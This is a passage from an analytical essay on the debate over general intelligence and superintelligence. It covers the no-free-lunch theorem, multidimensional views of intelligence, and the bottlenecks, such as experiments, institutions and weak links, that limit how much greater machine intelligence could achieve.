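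Some of Pinker's evidence is out of date. He wrote in 2022 that nobody used GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading language model, to answer email or draft a legal brief, except to show that it could imitate one. People now routinely use a single language model for both, and for programming and translation. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe such chatbots as more general than a typical narrow system, though arguably still much narrower than people. Such a model falls short of an algorithm that does everything, but it serves many goals rather than one.

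### Are people general?

LeCun objects even to calling people generally intelligent. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is "actually quite specialized". On a podcast in December 2025, he called people's generality an illusion, according to *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* on the technology news site The Decoder. He gave the example of chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't search through enough possible continuations or hold enough of them in memory.

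Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, set out the argument in full in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world. Walking feels easy because our ancestors' lives depended on it, but it is much harder for computers than chess, which feels hard to us. Researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, is therefore good only by human standards, since a programmer can now write a much stronger player without great difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that our intelligence feels general to us because we don't notice the tasks we can't do.

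Demis Hassabis replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is success across all computable environments. Hassabis called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation any other computer can. But he granted that any finite system must specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from.

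Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. They are right that Hassabis's test is too easy to pass. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory and time could also run any learning procedure, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. But their own test is too hard, because everything finite, whether a person or a thermostat, handles only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. A person can still handle a far wider range of problems than a thermostat can with the time and memory each actually has. Generality in that sense comes in degrees, and people have a lot of it.

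Hassabis's better argument was that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues write that people adapt extremely well within the range of tasks they evolved to address. If that range includes designing aircraft, it is very wide. People also wrote the programs that beat them at chess, so their unaided play is a poor measure of what they can get done.

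Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This resembles Chollet's definition, except that they reject the word "general" and don't want human performance as the benchmark. It also fits LeCun's more recent suggestion, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, that current language models aren't intelligent, because real intelligence consists in solving new problems without prior training.

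The proposal is an odd alternative to generality, because a system that could learn to outdo people at anything they do would have far broader abilities than any person. A commenter in the forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noticed the same oddity in LeCun's earlier statements: he denied that there is such a thing as AGI, but accepted that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. Much of his dispute with Hassabis is therefore about terminology, and neither rejects the claim that machines could become very broadly capable.

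They do differ on whether one system should try to do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system with finite resources has less for each task as it takes on more. Training on one task can also make a system worse at another when the two compete for the same capacity, which researchers call negative transfer. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor. They doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would predict structures as well as AlphaFold does.

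This is a sensible engineering argument, but it has two limits, both of which Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge. Learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and a combined system might match the specialist if it sent each task to a suitable specialized part. A customer who bought such a system would have one machine that could both predict protein structures and fold laundry, regardless of its internal design.

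The argument also applies only when the specialist and the generalist have similar resources. A modern phone does arithmetic much faster than a pocket calculator from the 1970s, although arithmetic is a tiny part of what the phone does. Similarly, a broad AI system with far more computing power could overtake an older specialist. Someone might then use that power to build a better specialist, but the broad system would still have gained in both breadth and skill.

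### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which people often cite to show that general-purpose methods are impossible. Under the theorem, no method performs better than any other when results are averaged equally over all possible problems. David Wolpert published the first version, for systems that learn from examples, in 1996. He and William Macready published a version for search in 1997.

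Suppose a learner finds out that three mushrooms are safe and has to predict whether a fourth is safe or poisonous. Two possible worlds fit what it has seen, one where the fourth mushroom is safe and one where it is poisonous. If both worlds count equally, each prediction is right in half of them, and no amount of cleverness can improve on this. The same applies to every further mushroom. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) give the general result for yes-or-no questions in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*: if all possible worlds count equally, every learner averages 50% on the examples it hasn't seen.

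In a search problem, the aim is to find the best option, such as the lowest point in a landscape, by trying a few. Wolpert (2020) points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that, averaged over all possible landscapes, a method that always heads downhill does no better than one that always heads uphill. If a method beats random search on some problems, it must do worse on the others by the same total amount.

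The result depends on the equal weights and on the set of problems. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint state that, for a finite set of search problems, all methods have the same average performance if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". This means that shuffling which result belongs to which option in any problem in the set always produces another problem in the set.

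Real landscapes don't meet this condition. The ground a metre away is usually at about the same height as the ground under you, which is why walking downhill is a good way to find a valley. If you shuffled all the heights, you would get a field of random spikes unlike anywhere on Earth. A set that contains the real landscapes but not the shuffled ones isn't closed under permutation, so some methods do better on it than others. Igel and Toussaint report that the problem classes that matter in practice are unlikely to be closed.

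Goldblum and colleagues make the same point using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. If every string of some length is equally likely, the chance that a program at least k bits shorter than the string can produce it is at most 2^(1−k). For 21 bits, that is about one in a million. Almost all of the possible problems in the theorem are therefore noise, with no pattern to learn. Real datasets compress far more than this, which shows they have patterns.

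To find out whether different fields share this kind of structure, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on matters such as airline delays and whether people click on a link, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned patterns that held for new cases, even though the data had no spatial structure. They also found that GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences produced by simple rules, and that even untrained language models with random settings did this. They conclude that one learning method, flexible but biased toward simple patterns, can work in many fields. These results are good evidence against the view that each field needs its own method. They are weaker evidence that one trained system can do many jobs, because a method that can learn any one of a hundred jobs won't necessarily produce a system that can do all hundred.

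Researchers disagree about how to describe the way around the no free lunch theorem. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some methods have an advantage if simpler problems get more weight, as they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption behind the theorem absurd for any real situation, because it would make all general learning futile. Wolpert replies that such arguments don't refute the theorem, because the advantage comes from assuming a particular weighting of problems. He also denies that the theorem was ever a recommendation to weight all problems equally.

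Wolpert adds that we can't choose a method just by observing that some problems are more common than others. A method performs well if its assumptions match the problems that come up. This is correct, but it doesn't favour specialists. Many different tasks involve the same physical laws, human languages and kinds of cause and effect, so one set of assumptions might match a great many of them, though the theorem doesn't show how many.

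Goldfeder and colleagues use the no free lunch theorem to argue that no single method works best for every problem. The theorem applies to people too, so it doesn't rule out AI overtaking them. A superintelligence would only need to be better than people, not the best possible system at anything.

### Minds with many dimensions

Kelly objects to ranking intelligence on a single scale. In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that people picture intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the lower rungs, geniuses near the top and AI about to climb past them. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a blue whale. Nobody has a measure for this. Squirrels can remember for years where they buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but they are much worse than people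 at other things. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that are mostly different from ours. Aircraft fly with propellers and fixed wings, a method no animal uses, and he thinks the most useful machines will similarly think in ways no animal does. He doesn't expect any one of them to do everything better than people, because engineers always have to make trade-offs. A mind built for every purpose would be like a Swiss army knife, adequate at many jobs and excellent at none. Kelly points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a group can beat a person at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

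The trade-off argument has the same weakness here as in Goldfeder and colleagues' paper, because it compares designs with equal resources. It can also be used against Kelly, who regards the human mind as one very specific compromise, shaped by the need to survive on this planet. To surpass people at everything, a machine would only have to beat that compromise, not the best possible design for each task.

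Kelly also suggests that every dimension of intelligence has a limit, and asks why people couldn't already have reached it. However, a limit can be very far away. The speed of light is finite, but it is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest sprinter.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), accepts for the sake of argument everything Kelly wrote in favour of many dimensions. The blogger considers it an open question whether machine intelligence will always be a bundle of separate abilities, but argues that "smarter" can have a clear meaning even if it is. Playing center field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is better than the blogger at all of them, and so is a better center fielder, however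 much throwing matters compared with hitting. On this view, machines will pass people gradually, in one ability after another, and there may be no single moment when they become smarter.

A commenter objected that we know what skills a center fielder needs, but have no such list for intelligence. This makes it hard to check whether a machine is better at everything, but it isn't a reason to think that no machine could be.

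### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more careful than Kelly in developing the idea that intelligence has many dimensions. They criticize the "linear model", on which AI progresses from narrow systems through human-level intelligence to superintelligence. They note that even the idea of exponential growth in intelligence depends on this model, because plotting the curve requires a single quantity on the vertical axis.

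Chilson and Schwitzgebel find the human level a poor landmark on an axis of intelligence. The landmark shifts, because people stop treating a skill as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. It is also arbitrary, because it measures other minds by the tasks that people care about. People can't detect weak electric fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation. A dolphin that judged us by our performance in the sea would think we were very stupid, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that we are just as unfair to a language model if we expect it to succeed wherever we do.

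They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it works or behaves like ours, and "strange" to the degree that it doesn't. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman ability in some areas and surprising failures in others, even within one field. Here they build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls a machine with this mixture a "savant system".

Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image recognition as an example. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that recognizes thousands of objects mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Critics have taken the mistakes as proof that the programs never understood anything. But optical illusions cause people to make systematic visual mistakes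 too, and we don't conclude from them that humans lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution both sides of the AI debate against judging whether a system has broad ability from one bizarre failure or one brilliant result. An employer can assume that an accountant who handles difficult tax cases can also add up a column of figures, because in people the two skills usually go together. With a strange intelligence, the employer would have to check both.

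They also predict that uneven systems are much likelier than a superintelligence that outdoes people in virtually everything. As long as machines and people have different architectures, they write, people will probably keep some advantages. This prediction doesn't follow from the rest of their argument. A different architecture gives good reason to expect an uneven profile, but it doesn't determine how weak the weakest abilities will be. If all of a machine's abilities improve, even its weakest ones may eventually pass the human level, and its profile could still be just as uneven.

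### Comparing systems without a single scale

The strongest part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case concerns how tasks are weighted. Somebody could divide all cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type should count, test a system on all of them and combine the results into a single score, such as an intelligence of 3.56 according to Model X. But there would always be a Model Y, about equally plausible, that produced a very different number.

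Much can depend on how types of task are weighted. In an invented example with three types, Model X gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and Model Y gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on task type 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Score on task type 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score on task type 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Total under Model X | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
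| Total under Model Y | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

A is more intelligent than B according to Model X, and less intelligent according to Model Y. A comes out ahead whenever type 1 gets more than three sevenths of the total weight, with the rest going to types 2 and 3. The scores alone can't determine whether type 1 should get that much. The sizes of the gaps also depend on the weights, so a claim that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another, or that intelligence is growing exponentially, has no meaning until somebody specifies the weights and the scoring. A buyer, however, can choose weights to suit the work, and one who needs only type 1 should pick A.

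System C comes first under both models, and would do so under any others with positive weights. Its lead over A is

0.05 × w₁ + 0.4 × w₂ + 0.45 × w₃,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights. Every term is positive, so the total must be positive too. The same is true of its lead over B. In general, a system that scores higher on every task ranks higher whatever the weights are, provided that they are all positive. The totals don't even have to be sums. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention formulas that punish serious incompetence at an important task, and C would win under these as well, so long as doing better at a task never lowers the result.

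The absence of a single scale therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence. A machine that was better than people at every cognitive task would be more intelligent than people under any reasonable weighting of those tasks.

Bostrom's definition is less demanding, since it requires superiority only in virtually all domains. Suppose people score 0.5 on every type of task, while a machine scores 0.9 on all but one, where it scores 0.1. In a weighted sum, the machine stays ahead unless that one type gets at least half of the total weight. But a weighted sum may be too generous to the machine. If every other job depends on the skill it is bad at, such as noticing when an instruction makes no sense, a small weight would understate the damage.

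Whether one mind is better than another at every task also depends on how finely we divide the tasks. A self-driving car that is safer than human drivers on average may be worse than them in snow. If driving counts as one task, the car is better at it, but if driving in snow counts as a separate task, the car is no longer better at everything. With a long enough list of tasks, almost no mind is better than any other at all of them. Adults outdo four-year-olds at nearly everything, but a four-year-old who moves abroad will usually end up with a better accent than an adult who does. Most people would still say that adults are more capable.

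## The case that things other than intelligence limit what gets done

A machine that outdid people at every cognitive task might still get little more done than they do. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) introduces the marginal return to intelligence with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. The marginal return to intelligence is how much more gets done when intelligence rises a little and everything else stays fixed. Anyone who thinks this return is low can accept that superintelligence is possible, or even close, and still doubt that it would be very useful.

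### Power and tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects depend on power rather than on intelligence as such. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as people had before technology, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In a sense, Narayanan and Kapoor write, modern people are already superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors.

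Aaronson argued that machines could escape the limits that childbirth and a tight energy budget placed on the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that people escaped those limits long ago by using tools, and that AI is one more tool. In a later post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that when people are compared with machines, better AI often improves the results of both, because the people can use it too. They see no useful sense in which an AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

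"AI as Normal Technology" treats chess as an exception. A person paired with a chess program can hardly improve on the moves it suggests, because the game rewards fast calculation. The paper predicts that few real tasks will be like this, and that trained people will keep up with AI at forecasting elections, for example. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people control the rest.

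We learn less than it seems from comparing an AI with a person who has the same AI. Even a person who contributes nothing can always copy the AI's answer, so the pair never has to do worse than the AI alone, apart from some lost time.

The comparison with our ancestors is also incomplete, because it shows only that people with similar brains can have very different amounts of power. Chimpanzees have had as much time as humans to invent the steam engine, and their brains are surely part of the reason they haven't. Intelligence and tools seem to depend on each other, like pilots and planes, so a lack of either can limit what gets done.

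Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about what happens after somebody invents a better AI method. Developers have to build products with it, people have to decide to use them, and organizations have to change how they work. A more capable model doesn't automatically speed up these stages. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but over more than two decades, because each round of practice on real roads had to be safe before developers could attempt a larger one.

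American factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. They had to learn how to do this by trial and error, and better generators would not have removed that need.

For these reasons Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They don't think self-improving AI systems would change this, because many of the limits, such as a hospital's procedures, lie outside the systems. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrives. Their historical examples are evidence of delay rather than of a permanent limit, since electricity did eventually transform factories.

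### What is scarce when intelligence is plentiful

Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that outside factors limit what intelligence can do but expects much larger and faster gains. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can run as millions of copies, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. His essay lists five things that would limit it.

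- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead, however much computation is available.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments. Amodei gives nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies that worked but had much less impact than they could have had.
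- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Most of these limits matter less over longer periods. Physicists this year have to use the accelerators that exist, but over 20 years they could design and build a bigger one. Amodei therefore expects a very intelligent system to be badly held up at first and then to find ways around more and more of the obstacles, though never around physical laws. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with him that the obstacles exist, but they expect them to last for decades rather than years.

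He applies the same reasoning to AI that improves AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than many people imagine, because an even more intelligent system would have to wait for the same experiments.

### A thousandfold faster scientist

Pinker raised the problem of waiting in his exchange with Aaronson. He remarked that scientists who thought a thousand times faster would not make science a thousand times faster. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes k times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, then the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

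1 / (1 − p + p/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program will run when they speed up only part of it.

Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of waiting for experiments. If the scientists thought a thousand times faster, the eight years would shrink to about three days. The project would still take about two years and three days, so it would finish about five times faster. Another thousandfold speed-up in thinking would save less than three more days.

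| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

This table shows how many times faster the whole project goes. Most of the benefit comes from the first increases in thinking speed, unless the project is almost entirely thinking. The result depends heavily on the share of the work that is thinking, which nobody has measured for science as a whole. That share may be close to 100% in mathematics, while a study of whether a diet prevents heart disease is mostly waiting.

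The share of time spent thinking can also change. Scientists today often run an experiment because working out the answer would take them longer. If thinking took almost no time, they would work out more of the answers and run fewer experiments, so an estimate based on how they spend their time now would understate the possible gain. Still, no single project can go ten times faster if more than a tenth of the time it now takes is waiting that nobody can shorten.

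### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones has applied similar reasoning to whole economies through the idea of weak links. Production often depends on steps that can't replace one another, so the weakest step limits the output. A restaurant with no waiters serves few meals, however good its menu is. If AI greatly improves some steps, the steps it doesn't improve will increasingly determine how much gets produced.

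How much this matters depends on how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As σ rises, it gets easier to use more of one and less of the other. In a standard model of production, if one input accounts for a share s of costs and becomes unlimited while all the others stay fixed, output rises by a factor of

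(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)), as long as σ is below 1.

With thinking at 80% of costs, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in output when thinking becomes unlimited |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 625 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

At 0.5 the gain is fivefold, as in the ten-year project. At 0.8 thinking can replace enough of the other inputs to make the weak links a minor problem. So two people who agree that intelligence needs complements can still disagree greatly about how useful more of it would be, if one thinks experiments are nearly irreplaceable and the other thinks clever analysis can usually make up for missing ones.

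The model also holds the other inputs fixed, which is too pessimistic if people can switch to other work. Suppose a laboratory has 80 people who think and 20 who run experiments. If machines took over the thinking and the 80 retrained to run experiments, the laboratory could run five times as many, given enough equipment. This would help where a shortage of staff limits the work, but not where researchers have to wait, for example for mice to age.

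Narayanan and Kapoor write that when people automate a task, its cost and value tend to fall sharply, and workers concentrate on what machines can't yet do. If analysis were automated, a firm that once paid a great deal for a clever analysis would pay very little for it and spend its money on whatever was still scarce. The firm might be much more productive because intelligence had become cheap, but a little more intelligence would add almost nothing.

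### A model of search

In the calculations so far, greater intelligence only makes thinking faster. It can also help people choose what to test, which was Pinker's point about searching only where true theories are likely to be. Hendrik Luuk models this second effect in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026).

In his model, a searcher faces a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction r of them would prove useful if tested. The searcher's intelligence is a number b between 0 and 1. With probability b, the searcher picks the best hypothesis in the pool. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore b + (1 − b)r. If every test takes the same time, a searcher with intelligence b₁ makes discoveries faster than one with intelligence b₂ by a factor of

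[b₁ + (1 − b₁)r] / [b₂ + (1 − b₂)r].

If b₁ is 0.9, b₂ is 0.1, and one hypothesis in ten is useful, the stronger searcher succeeds in 91% of its tests and the weaker one in 19%, so the stronger is 4.8 times as fast.

| Fraction of hypotheses that are useful | Advantage of the stronger searcher |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 |
| Almost none | just under 9 |

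When every hypothesis is useful, good judgement has no advantage over choosing at random. Judgement helps more when useful hypotheses are rare, but its advantage never exceeds 9.

This ceiling comes from two of the model's assumptions. One is that intelligence affects which test the searcher runs but not how long a test takes. Even a perfect searcher needs one test for each discovery, so intelligence can only eliminate wasted tests. If the stronger searcher could also run each test faster, we would multiply its advantage by the ratio of the weaker searcher's test time to its own. With tests that take a tenth of the time, the advantage at r = 0.1 would be 48 instead of 4.8, and the ceiling would be 90. If there were no limit to how fast tests could become, there would be no ceiling.

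The other assumption is that the weaker searcher picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time, however many bad ones surround it, so on average it wastes no more than nine tests in ten. That success rate would be remarkable in a pool of a billion candidates. Luuk also considers a searcher that picks the best hypothesis only 0.9% of the time, which raises the ceiling on the stronger searcher's advantage from 9 to 100. A searcher without this ability (b₂ = 0) could fall behind by any amount as useful hypotheses became rarer. The model therefore gives no general limit on how much faster than people a superintelligence could make discoveries.

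Luuk also ran simulations in which hypotheses affect one another's value, and the searcher can test some only after confirming others. He measured how long each searcher took to make all the discoveries it could. In a scenario meant to represent software, where a test takes one unit of time, the stronger searcher needed 10.5 units on average and the weaker one 90.3. In a scenario meant to represent physical experiments, where a test takes 100 units, they needed 979 and 8,753. The stronger searcher was therefore 8.6 times as fast as the weaker one in the first scenario and 8.9 times as fast in the second. But it took about 11 times as long with physical experiments as the weaker one did with software. A system could therefore make discoveries much faster than people and still progress slowly where tests take a long time.

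Unavoidable delays reduce the advantage of greater intelligence. When Luuk added ten steps requiring authorization to the software scenario, each taking 20 times as long as an ordinary test, the stronger searcher's time rose from 10.5 to 51.5 and the weaker one's from 90 to 146. The stronger searcher had been 8.6 times as fast and was now only 2.8 times as fast. It had been wasting little time, so the required waiting made up most of its total.

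Luuk supports the model with the example of Archimedes, who was brilliant but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, long records of the planets' movements and the results of nineteenth-century experiments on light. A much faster or cleverer Archimedes might have invented the notation and calculus, which are products of thought, but he could not have produced the planetary records or experimental results by thinking. The Higgs boson is a better example of missing data. Physicists predicted it in 1964, and nobody detected it until 2012. More intelligent physicists might have built the necessary accelerator sooner, but they could not have confirmed the prediction without one.

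### Ways around the bottleneck

Luuk assumes that intelligence never changes the resources a test requires. He calls this the model's strongest structural commitment, and it is the assumption that people with high hopes for AI are most likely to reject. A better scientist can design an experiment that answers more than one question. In a medical trial, for example, researchers can give some patients drug A, some drug B, some both and some neither. If the drugs don't interfere with each other, this single trial evaluates both with about as many patients as a trial of one would need. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would add little, because his best searcher already wastes almost no tests. But if one test can confirm two discoveries, even a searcher that wastes none can make discoveries twice as fast.

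Another way to make progress is to run many experiments at once, though this doesn't shorten any single line of research. If a treatment requires five experiments in a row and each takes a year, it will take five years however many laboratories there are. But a thousand laboratories could work on a thousand treatments in those five years. Amodei relies on this distinction when he predicts that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very skeptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

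His prediction also depends on a claim about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that the same few people often make several, that the projects are often small and poorly funded, and that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which derives from a bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known of the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

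This evidence is suggestive but not strong. People who make one famous discovery get better laboratories and students, which helps them make another. The CRISPR delay was partly a failure of imagination, but biologists also lacked data. They first reported the strange repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but didn't show that they were part of an immune system until 2007. An important clue came from matching bacterial DNA with the DNA of viruses, and in 1987 scientists had sequenced very little of either. A cleverer biologist might have saved some of those years, but would still have needed those sequences.

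Simulation could replace some experiments. Amodei hopes that better cell and animal models, or computer simulations, will predict how drugs affect people, so that fewer rounds of human testing are needed. He cites AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures far better than decades of physics models did, though he notes that it is a narrow tool in a narrow field. AlphaFold also learned from a large collection of structures that scientists had determined experimentally, and many questions in biology have no such collection.

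Luuk makes the related point that a new method of testing is itself a hypothesis. Someone has to check it against reality, which takes as long as the real events being tested. But they may only have to do this once. Suppose a laboratory spends three years validating a simulation, which then answers in a day a question that used to take a year. The simulation wastes time if the laboratory has only one question, but it cuts the time needed for 20 questions that have to follow one another from 20 years to a little over three. Luuk concedes that his simulations don't capture this possibility.

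Some delays also exist only because current results are poor. Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and researchers need many patients to distinguish such a small benefit from chance. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many patients. Amodei cites the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in about nine months, as an example of how fast approval can be when something works very well. The pandemic also sped up the trials, because so many people were catching the virus that there were soon enough cases to compare.

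The same argument fails for effects that take decades to appear. Amodei thinks AI could help double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but he admits in a footnote that we might not know it had succeeded. To confirm that a treatment lets people live to 150, researchers would have to either wait decades or find an early sign of ageing that reliably predicts lifespan.

Readers on the forum LessWrong thought that Amodei conceded too much. One asked how anybody could be confident that there was no way to speed up or avoid his bottlenecks, when AI might put more intellectual work into a problem than civilization has put into any topic so far. Another suggested that human-like robots could carry out experiments at least ten times faster than people could, and expected AI to develop molecular-scale manufacturing, which would make experiments faster still.

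The first reader is right that a bottleneck for people might not be one for a superintelligence. But the fact that nobody has proved something impossible is weak evidence that anyone will do it soon. The robots are the more useful suggestion because we can see which delays they would reduce. They could prepare samples all night, but the bacteria in them wouldn't grow any faster.

### When the bottleneck is other people

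A superintelligence could face a harder problem if it needs people to act differently. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, argues that poverty and climate change are difficult partly because many people and organizations that habitually pursue their own short-term interests would have to cooperate. A solution would have to work, be affordable, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone. The chapter points out that there may be no such solution, and that even if there is, it might be extremely hard to carry out.

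The chapter also presents a dilemma. A maximally intelligent system, one with every cognitive ability at the highest possible level, would need vast computing power and might take too long to find an answer. A more limited system would be easier to build and could concentrate on what matters for the problem, but its developers might unknowingly remove the ability needed to solve it. The chapter adds that extra abilities can even be a burden, since they use energy and may bring in more information than their owner can sort through.

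The first half of the dilemma is doubtful. Telling relevant from irrelevant information is a cognitive ability, so a system that had every ability to the highest degree should be excellent at it. It should also be able to give a good answer by a deadline. The second half is more reasonable as a warning, but it doesn't show that a limited system would fail, since people are limited too and have solved many problems.

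The standard for a solution is also too strict. Hardly any policy is acceptable to everyone, and a partial solution can still be very useful. Some solutions also don't require people to become less selfish. If someone invented a power source cheaper than coal, most electricity companies would want to switch to it for their own benefit. Better technology can therefore turn a problem of cooperation into one of engineering. It can't do this when people disagree about what they want, as in a dispute over who should own a piece of land.

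The chapter's main conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Some people have proposed expanding AI quickly, even if its energy use worsens climate change, because they expect a future superintelligence to solve the problem. The chapter argues that we don't have enough reason to expect this and so should not take the risk. One can agree and still think a superintelligence would probably be very useful, because a benefit can be probable without being certain enough to justify the risk.

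Institutions can delay a change even when almost everybody would gain from it. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century although the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. A more intelligent system could design a better replacement, but the lack of a good design may not be the cause of the delay. An official would still have to approve the change, a legislature would have to fund it, and controllers would have to learn the new system while continuing to direct flights.

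They also describe a bottleneck caused by competition. In law, for example, a firm with better AI can prepare more arguments in less time, but so can the opposing firm. Each client has good reason to pay for the better system, because a client without it would be more likely to lose. If both have it, the case may just involve more documents, and the judge still has to read them.

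## Whether skill spreads across fields: narrow systems and general models

Board games have almost none of the bottlenecks that slow down medicine or law, such as waiting for cells to grow or for an official to sign a form, and machines surpassed people at them years ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. These programs show that a machine can far exceed people at a difficult intellectual task. Whether they are evidence for anything broader depends on why they succeeded and how far their skill extends.

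### Why machines mastered board games

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and never change. A program programmed with them can work out exactly what position each move will produce, so it can look many moves ahead without error. A doctor considering a new treatment has no complete set of rules for predicting how the human body will respond. Every chess game also ends in a clear win, loss or draw, which the program can determine without human help. Practice is easy to arrange too, because the program can play both sides.

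AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, took full advantage of these conditions. Its neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, estimates how promising each legal move is and who will probably win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore the most promising moves and what might follow them, and it usually finds a better move than the network's first guess. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess better matches the result of the search and its forecast better matches the outcome of the game. The next search then starts from better estimates. Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games while learning chess. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

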